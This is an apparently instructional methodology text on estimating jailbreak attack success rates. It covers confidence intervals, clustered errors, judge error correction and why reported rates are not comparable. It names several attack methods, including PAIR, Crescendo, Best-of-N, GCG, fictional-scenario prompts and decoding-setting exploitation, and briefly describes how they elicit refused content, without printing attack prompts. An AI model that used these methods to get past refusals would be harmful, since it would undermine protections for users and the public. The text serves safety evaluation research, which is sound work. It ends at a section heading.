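# Estimating how jailbreak and misuse success rates vary with attack settings

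## What an attack success rate estimates

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of querying, that gets a language model to carry out a request its developer trained it to refuse. A misuse evaluation measures how often this happens. The evaluator sends the model a set of harmful requests, either plainly or through an attack, and a judge labels each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a classifier, a search for refusal phrases, or a second language model given written criteria. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses labeled as successes.

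Some of these exercises are now very large. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm. The study includes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and every apparent success was independently judged a second time.

Nearly every attack also has settings that the evaluator must choose, such as the prompt template, the number of conversation rounds, the number of worked examples placed before the request, or the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. A configuration is a combination of values for these settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that success rates vary substantially across configurations, while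 many papers report results for only a few. So a single success rate doesn't show how well an attack works in other configurations.

### Success as a probability

For a request q and a configuration x, a run is one response, or one whole conversation, that the model produces and a judge then labels. The success probability p(q, x) is the chance that a run yields a response that truly meets the evaluator's definition of harm. Each run is then a Bernoulli trial, with outcome 1 (success) with probability p(q, x) and 0 (failure) otherwise. A replicate is a further run with the same q and x, differing only by chance. The response surface is p as a function of the attack settings x. An evaluator can plot it for a single request or for the average over a set of requests.

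The Bernoulli model assumes that p is fixed across replicates. Some attacks violate this assumption because they revise the prompt based on earlier refusals. The usual remedy is to count the whole search for a successful prompt as one run.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, shows why success should be treated as a probability even for plain requests. He put 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. He collected 20 responses per request from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language-model judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label. At temperature 1.0, 12.6 to 23.6% changed label across the five seeds. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next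 word, 4.9 to 12.0% did, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic on the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. His count includes changes between refusal and partial compliance, so the share of requests that switched between failure and success under any one definition of success may be smaller. For requests that did switch, a single run gives a poor estimate of p.

### Different quantities under one name

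Evaluators usually report a summary of p(q, x) over many requests and configurations rather than p(q, x) itself, and these summaries differ. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared two system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on success rates from 200-attempt campaigns, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

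An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose two models, A and B, have the following success probabilities on two requests under two configurations.

| | Model A, x₁ | Model A, x₂ | Model B, x₁ | Model B, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request q₁ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Request q₂ | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

These numbers are true values, with no sampling noise or judge error. Even so, the quantities that papers report as the success rate rank the models differently.

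| Quantity | Model A | Model B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over requests at x₁ | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Average over requests at x₂ | 0.10 | 0.25 | B |
| Average over requests and both configurations | 0.20 | 0.225 | B |
| Maximum over configurations of the average over requests | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts at x₁, averaged over requests | 0.50 | 0.89 | B |
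| Configurations where the average over requests exceeds 0.15 | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ | B |
| Configurations where the average over requests exceeds 0.28 | x₁ | none | A |

Almost all of Model A's weakness is on one request under one configuration, which gives it the higher maximum. More attempts at x₁ don't help the attacker on q₂, where the chance of success is zero. Model B's success probabilities are modest, but with repeated attempts the chance of at least one success grows on both requests.

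The average over configurations also depends on an implicit choice of weights. The table weights x₁ and x₂ equally, but an evaluator who expects attackers to use x₁ more than 60% of the time would find model A more vulnerable on this measure too.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the maximum, which is the success rate of the single best configuration applied to every request, from the chance that at least one configuration works on a given request. With one run at each configuration, that chance is 0.37 for model A and 0.40 for model B, which reverses their order under the maximum. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both measures. When an evaluator picks the best configuration and reports its rate from the same runs, the reported maximum tends to be too high, because that configuration ranked first partly by luck.

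Some evaluators instead require consistency. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". This rate can only fall as k increases, unlike the chance of at least one success, which can only rise with more attempts.

### Why observed rates vary

Two evaluators can agree on the target quantity and still get different numbers. One reason is randomness in generation, which Larsen measured. Its effect on the estimate shrinks with more replicates, and a confidence interval expresses how much remains.

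The choice of requests also affects the estimate. *New Report* (February 2026), which summarises guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST's guidance also splits the variance in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The guidance concerns accuracy tests, but the same split applies to harmful requests, where repeating the same requests more times reduces only the variance from inconsistency. The requests may also be poor examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political category of one published test set with the OpenAI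 policy that the set was meant to reflect. They judged that compliance would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly not violate it for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

Changing attack settings can reverse how two attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B using 50 requests. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, scored 32% with one response per request, and a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack up to five responses per request, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, and they did not repeat the experiment, so it is unknown how much of the change in scores came from the number of responses.

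Many attacks are themselves random, since they draw random variations of a prompt or have another language model write it. Monteuuis and colleagues reran attacks with five random seeds. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate differed between seeds by at most 20 percentage points, but in one group it differed by 50. Some of that spread reflects the small test set, because with only ten requests, one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points.

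Judges add variation too. A language-model judge samples its output, so it can give the same response two different labels. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 and required all ten of its verdicts to be "harmful", the success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, fell from 86% to 32%. Different judges also apply different standards. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 plain requests and counted the requests with at least one success. The share was 100% with a keyword search, 80% with a classifier and 50% with a language-model judge.

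Finally, a model that a company hosts can change while its name stays the same, so p(q, x) also depends on the date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 of 189 hosted endpoints, which were monitored hourly for more than four months. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded 69,600 values of the code that OpenAI attaches to a response to identify the serving setup. Even the steadiest name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different codes. A new code does not necessarily mean new behaviour, and OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers. However, Chen and colleagues, cited in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did change over several months, including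 in their safety behaviour. A team that fails to reproduce an earlier success rate on a hosted model therefore cannot easily tell whether the original work was wrong, the method differed, or the model changed.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue by analogy with clinical trials. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would not show which treatment is better, however many patients took part. They say an ASR likewise estimates a population quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. To define it, the evaluator has to specify what counts as success, the distribution the requests come from, and what knowledge and resources the attacker is allowed.

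Two attack success rates support a claim about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if two conditions hold. First, the quantities they estimate (the estimands) must be meaningful to compare, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. It is not valid if the requests are not really harmful, or if the judge errs more often on one model than on another. A larger sample does not correct a failure of either condition.

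The first condition allows the estimands to differ in some respects. The authors accept comparing two categories of harm, which necessarily involve different requests, if both sets reflect what real users ask.

Their main example is Generation Exploitation, an attack that Huang and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, meaning temperature and related controls on how the model selects words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which optimises a string of characters added to the request. The 0.89 came from 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 decoding configurations, while the 0.31 came from one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, a scoring model selected the most promising of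 the 392 responses, and the request counted as a success if that response passed the judge.

The number of tries alone could produce a gap of that size. If every response to every request had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 392 responses per request would give a success rate of about 89%.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by drawing 49 responses per request at each of the 49 configurations and at two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. This happened because, at higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes largely offset each other in the average, but a small chance per response adds up over 49 responses.

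A further test on Llama 2 7B Chat sampled 50 responses at temperature 2.0 to each of 160 unmodified requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

In this example, 0.89 and 0.31 measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that either Generation Exploitation or GCG is the stronger attack. The authors suggest scoring 392 of the 500 character strings that GCG passes through during its search, but they do not report the result. They also found that the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature on the 7B chat model than on the 13B model, so decoding settings appear to have some effect of their own on the 7B model.

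Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks can differ in computation even when they use the same number of responses. This applies here because GCG runs hundreds of optimisation steps on each request, whereas Generation Exploitation runs none. An evaluator could reasonably model either an attacker who can resample freely or one with a fixed amount of computation, but has to choose between them before comparing the two attacks on a common quantity.

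The designs in the following sections estimate different properties of p(q, x). Repeated runs estimate its value for one request and one configuration. Grids of settings show its average, spread and maximum over the configurations tested. Regression and hierarchical models estimate how much each setting and each request contributes. Curves in the number of attempts give the chance of at least one success in N attempts. Emulators predict p(q, x) at untested configurations, and adaptive sampling chooses which configuration to test next to find either the maximum or the region above a limit. Rare-event methods estimate probabilities so small that an ordinary number of runs would probably produce no successes.

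## Repeating the same attack: sampling noise and variance

### Intervals for one success probability

The simplest experiment puts one request to the model n times under one configuration and counts s successes. The observed rate p̂ = s/n estimates the success probability p. If the runs are independent, its standard error, meaning the typical distance between p̂ and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Because p is unknown, evaluators usually substitute p̂ for it when calculating the standard error, then report p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Such an interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. This normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed.

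The normal approximation is poor when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 50 runs, the observed rate is 6%, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the normal interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. The estimated standard error also shrinks as p̂ approaches 0 or 1. With no successes, it is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the true rate is known to be 0.

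The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error differently. It contains every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, where the standard error comes from the candidate value and not from p̂. Writing z for 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 50 runs, this gives 2.1% to 16.2%. The interval extends further above 6% than below it because counts vary more when p is larger, so a success probability of 15% could still produce only three successes.

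The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which three or fewer do. The interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

The last column of the table below gives the chance that each interval contains the true success probability when that probability is 2% and the evaluator makes 50 runs.

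| 95% interval | Result for 3 successes in 50 | Chance of containing a true p of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.6% to 12.6% | 64% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% | 98% |

The normal interval does so badly because 36% of such experiments produce no successes, and the interval then contains only zero. The problem is milder for moderate rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For 3 successes in 50, the Bayesian interval is 2.2% to 16.2%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

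These intervals are all wide. An evaluator needs about 540 runs of the same request to estimate a rate of 6% to within 2 percentage points.

### The variance of an average over requests

Most evaluations estimate an average over many requests, and then there are two sources of sampling error. Suppose the evaluator draws Q requests independently from a population in which p has variance σ², and runs each one r times. For a single request, the law of total variance splits the variance of the observed rate into the variance of p itself and the average variance of the runs around p:

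σ² + E[p(1 − p)]/r.

E[p(1 − p)] is the average over the population of the variance of one run. The average over Q independent requests has a variance Q times smaller:

σ²/Q + E[p(1 − p)]/(Qr).

More replicates shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both.

This example assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its mean is 10%, but about 23% of requests have a success probability below 1%, and about 8% have one above 30%. The variance of p is 0.015, and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.075. With a budget of 500 runs, the evaluator could choose any of these designs.

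| Design | Between-request term | Within-request term | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, 1 run each | 0.00003 | 0.00015 | 1.3 points |
| 100 requests, 5 runs each | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 1.7 points |
| 50 requests, 10 runs each | 0.00030 | 0.00015 | 2.1 points |

The within-request term is the same in every row because the total number of runs is the same. Running 50 requests ten times each estimates the average only as precisely as running 200 requests once each.

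These standard errors are for the average over the wider population of requests. If the evaluator only wants the average for the requests in the test set, the between-request term is zero and the standard error is about 1.2 points under each design.

New requests may also cost far more than new runs, since someone has to write them and check that they are really harmful. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of replicates that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

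r = √(E[p(1 − p)]/σ² × cost of a new request/cost of a run).

In the Beta example, if a new request costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of replicates is 10.

The benefit of repetition therefore depends on how much requests differ. Zhou and colleagues measured this on 99 programming problems, with 16 models, two prompts and five runs per problem, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have reduced the variance of the score by a factor of only 1.34, compared with 6 in the Beta example.

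Plain harmful requests may be closer to the programming problems. In Larsen's experiment, 72 to 82% of requests received the same label on all 20 responses, whereas a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution would produce about 42%. Requests under a jailbreak attack could behave differently, which an evaluator can check with a small pilot.

### Overdispersion and clustered standard errors

When the success probability p varies between requests, the number of successes per request spreads more widely than it would if every request had the same p, an effect called overdispersion. If p were exactly 10% for every request, about 35% of requests would have no successes in 10 runs and 0.2% would have five or more. If p instead followed a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which also has a mean of 10%, those figures would be 55% and 4%.

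With one run per request, an attack that works weakly on every request can't be distinguished from one that works strongly on a few. In both cases, each request yields a single 0 or 1, and about 10% of them are 1s. Running 500 requests once each gives the most precise average, but it doesn't show how p differs between requests. Measuring that requires at least two runs per request. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs was enough to estimate the between-problem and within-problem variances reasonably well.

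A common mistake is to pool all the runs and apply the binomial formula as if they were independent. In the example this gives a standard error of 1.3 points for every design, including the one where the correct figure is 2.1. The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between requests:

ρ = σ²/(σ² + E[p(1 − p)]).

Pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (r − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. In the Beta example ρ is 1/6, so with r = 10 runs per request the true variance is 2.5 times the pooled figure.

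The remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation between runs of the same request. When every request has the same number of runs, the evaluator can calculate it by averaging the runs of each request, taking the standard deviation of the Q averages, and dividing by √Q.

This correction also applies when the requests are related, such as several paraphrases of one task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied it to a reading-comprehension test that asks many questions about each passage, and the clustered standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

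Pooling can make intervals too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled Wilson intervals were about half the correct width for the wider population of problems, but about twice the correct width for the fixed set of 99 problems. They were too wide for the fixed set because pooling treats stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes. Bowyer and colleagues found the same in simulations, where only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success probability reached the correct coverage at every sample size. Multilevel models extend this idea to attack settings.

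### Comparing two configurations on the same requests

If an evaluator runs two configurations A and B on the same requests, much of the between-request variation cancels. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

Var(p_A − p_B)/Q + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/(Qr).

When the same requests are easy under both configurations, the first term is small. Suppose success probabilities under each configuration follow the Beta distribution above, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two configurations. With 100 requests and 5 runs per configuration, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 if each configuration had a separate set of 100 requests.

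Extra replicates also help more with shared requests, because most of the remaining variance comes from the runs. Going from 5 to 20 replicates cuts the standard error to 1.2 points with shared requests, but only to 1.9 points with separate ones.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics and coding. The noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from sampling questions, so averaging over several answers made much smaller differences detectable. This result seems likely to carry over to harmful requests, but that depends on how strongly success probabilities correlate across the models or configurations being compared.

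### What repetition changed in one safety evaluation

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a typical benchmark with a heavily repeated one. The study used 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 test set, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

The shallow phase sampled three responses per request at temperature 0. A safe response scored 1, a response that never clearly refused scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent response scored 0. The repeated phase sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. In this phase, a response counted as a failure unless the judge labeled it both safe and coherent.

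In the shallow phase, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, with average scores of 0.978 and 0.989. In the repeated phase at temperature 0, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's were failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow evaluation can hide large differences between models.

However, the number of runs can't explain the whole change. Three runs per request estimate the same average as 100 runs, only less precisely. Broadwater also reports how often each label occurred in the repeated phase, so those responses can be rescored on the shallow phase's scale. Gemma then gets about 0.876 and GPT-OSS about 0.924, which are about 10 and 6.5 points below their shallow scores. Chance variation in the 270 shallow responses would have a standard error of less than 2 points, so something other than the number of runs must have differed between the two phases.

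The choice of what to count as a failure matters as well.

| Responses that count as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is no use to an attacker, while most of Gemma's were responses that hedged without refusing. The first row is the closest to the probability of successful misuse. Gemma does worse in every row, so the two models rank in the same order in both phases, and only the size of the gap is uncertain.

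Even the first row is less precise than it would be with 9,000 independent responses per model. Treating the responses as independent gives Gemma's 5.4% a standard error of about 0.2 points. If each request always or never produced a harmful response, there would be only 90 independent observations and the standard error would be 2.4 points. The correct standard error for a wider population of requests is between the two.

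For the effect of temperature, Broadwater did calculate the intervals by resampling whole requests, which accounts for the clustering. Failure rates for three of the models were roughly stable between temperatures 0 and 0.8. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3%, so a higher temperature does not always make a model less safe on this measure.

One summary measure, the share of requests with no failures, can only fall as runs accumulate. It fell for all four models in the repeated phase. Evaluations should therefore be compared on this measure only at the same number of runs.

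### Success every time and success at least once

The same success probabilities can look alarming or reassuring, depending on whether the attacker needs one success or success every time. If runs are independent, a request with success probability p succeeds at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and succeeds in all k with probability p^k. If p follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution across requests, the average probability of success is 10% for one run, 45% for at least one of ten runs, and about 0.02% for all ten.

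"At least once" fits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer, such as someone with unlimited access to a model who wants a single set of instructions. "Every time" fits an attacker who needs reliability, for example because an automated system depends on each response and cannot check them. The single-run rate falls between these and fits an attacker who gets one try before the provider closes the account. For most chatbot misuse, "at least once" seems more realistic than "every time", so a low rate of consistent success would be falsely reassuring.

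The consistency rule of Monteuuis and colleagues, which requires all k verdicts to be "harmful", is meant for the "every time" case. They applied it to four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. They report in their abstract that the success rate drops by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In their detailed results, however, going from one evaluation to ten lowered the rate by only 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For example, PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

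Most or all of this fall seems to come from the judge, not the attack. With the judge's temperature set to 0, Monteuuis and colleagues found no fall between one evaluation and ten. If each evaluation had used a new response from the target model, some prompts would presumably have succeeded on one run and failed on another, even with a perfectly consistent judge. The flat curves therefore suggest that the judge scored the same response ten times. A response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time would then pass all ten evaluations only 35% of the time. This test filters out borderline responses, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work again.

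The study's confidence intervals also ignore clustering. An appendix describes Wilson intervals that treat 1,000 prompts with five attack seeds each as 5,000 independent observations. Five attacks on the same harmful request are not independent, because some requests are easier than others. The size of the test set is unclear, since the results section refers to a 10-prompt evaluation set. The next table shows the margin of error for an observed success rate of 50% at both sizes, with the number of observations divided by the design effect to account for clustering.

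| Correlation ρ between seeds on the same prompt | 1,000 prompts × 5 seeds | 10 prompts × 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | ±1.4 points | ±13 points |
| 1/6 | ±1.8 points | ±17 points |
| 0.5 | ±2.4 points | ±22 points |
| 1 (seeds always agree) | ±3.1 points | ±26 points |

With 1,000 prompts, clustering could roughly double the width of the interval, but differences of 12 points or more would still be clear. With 10 prompts, the margin before correcting for clustering is about as large as the smallest fall between one evaluation and ten (12 points). With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected margin is nearly as large as the largest fall (24 points). Comparisons on the same prompts would be more precise than these margins suggest, for the reason given above, but 10 prompts are still too few to show much about harmful requests in general.

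### When replicates are not valid

All these formulas assume that replicates are independent and have the same success probability. Caching breaks the independence. If the provider or the evaluator's own software returns a stored response whenever the same request arrives, 50 runs contain only one draw. A request with a 50% success probability would then show either 0 or 50 successes, and with 50 successes the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

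A fixed random seed can have the same effect, because the model makes the same random choices on every run. Setting the temperature to 0 has a less predictable effect. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted models ten times each at temperature 0, and the responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replicates at temperature 0 would therefore add almost no information for Haiku 4.5, but they would still be informative for Sonnet 4.6.

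Some evaluators lower the temperature to reduce noise in their results. Miller advises against this unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and repeated runs cannot reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging over repeated runs at one temperature does not remove the effect of choosing that temperature. It recommends reporting how results change with such choices alongside the main estimate.

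Silent model updates are harder to notice. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that drift between model versions looks like noise but is systematic, so evaluators have to test for it. Suppose a provider changes a model halfway through 500 runs of one request, and the success probability rises from 5% to 15%. The evaluator would expect about 50 successes and a Wilson interval of 7.7% to 12.9%, which contains neither 5% nor 15%.

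Recording the time of each run lets an evaluator compare early runs with late ones. Mixing the order of the runs also helps, because an update then affects all configurations equally. An evaluator who finishes one configuration before starting the next could easily mistake an update for an effect of the attack setting. Zhou and colleagues could not check their own data for drift because they submitted their requests in batches and did not know the order in which the providers processed them.

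## Errors in judging whether a response is harmful

More runs reduce sampling noise but do not correct a judge's labeling errors. Two rates describe these errors when the judge labels each response harmful or safe. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it labels harmful. Evaluators estimate both rates by comparing the judge's labels with human labels, which they treat as correct.

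### How judge errors change a success rate

If the true success rate is p, the judge's "harmful" labels come from the harmful responses it catches and the safe responses it gets wrong:

observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The table below applies this to a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of "harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
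| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |

The judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above. It makes a twentyfold difference between true rates of 1% and 20% look less than fourfold. With a true rate of 1% and 10,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would be about 5.4% to 6.3%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

Real judges can have errors of this size. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 responses. GPT-4 flagged 4.8% of harmless responses as harmful and missed 13.2% of harmful ones. A keyword-based judge missed the same share of harmful responses but flagged 53.2% of harmless ones.

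Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the judge in the table, an observed success rate of 22% becomes (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The estimator needs good estimates of both error rates, especially when attacks rarely succeed. GPT-4's false positive rate of 4.8% corresponds to 3 errors on 62 safe responses, which has a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 13.3%. An evaluator who observed a 5.9% success rate with GPT-4 as the judge could not tell whether the true rate was zero or about 5%.

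### False successes over many attempts

Judge errors matter more when a request counts as successful if any of K responses passes. Suppose the model never complies, and the judge independently mislabels each safe response with probability f. The chance of at least one false success is then

1 − (1 − f)^K.

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f = 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of K = 100 safe responses is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, f would have to be about 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 6,000 human-labeled safe responses with no judge errors.

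The independence assumption matters here too. If the judge made all its errors on half of the requests, at a rate of 2% per response, the average f would still be 1%, but only 43% of requests would have a false success after 100 attempts.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied this problem using 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in a request and samples up to 10,000 times, had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. After they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct), Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction may be too severe for requests with several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses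 per request instead of stopping at the first.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking apparent successes by hand, particularly for attacks that make many attempts. This removes false successes but doesn't find harmful responses that the judge missed.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests for each. They scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed written criteria for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The next table shows the success rates of four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

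| Attack | Refusal-phrase search | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional scenario) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first under both the phrase search and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. The authors reviewed Vicuna's 50 final responses for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, so the phrase search counts them as successes.

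The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B in some cases and more lenient in others, so no single adjustment would make their rates agree. Qwen3-30B may not always be the better judge, because it was not validated against independent labels and it also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its own scoring. Some conclusions did not depend on the judge. For example, Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three.

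The same study ran an experiment with 100 responses to each plain request. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to the phrase search, 50% according to Qwen3-30B, and about 42% according to an informal manual review. The phrase search counted some incoherent responses as successes. The manual review relied on one author's subjective criteria, so 42% is only a rough check, but it suggests that repeated sampling got real harmful answers to many requests, although far fewer than 100%.

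Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, because they may define harm differently. Measuring their errors requires human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general chat models given a short rubric. By majority vote, the annotators labeled 45% of the responses harmful. The false-positive rates and overall success rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

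| Judge | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 3% |

Gao concludes that the classifier flags too many harmless responses, while the chat models miss harmful ones. This describes the two Qwen models well, but Phi-3.5-mini makes both errors, with a false positive rate almost as high as the classifier's. All three chat models are small and used one untuned rubric, so these results don't show that larger models would miss as much harm.

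Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This gives 44% for the classifier, close to the human figure of 45%. The correction can't account for harmful responses the judge missed, so Qwen2.5-7B's rate would only go from 8.4% to 7.9%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so a value from one experiment may not apply to another. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the classifier would label about 20% as harmful. Multiplying that 20% by the validation set's precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula would return 5% if the classifier's TPR and FPR stayed the same.

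### When judge errors vary with the attack setting

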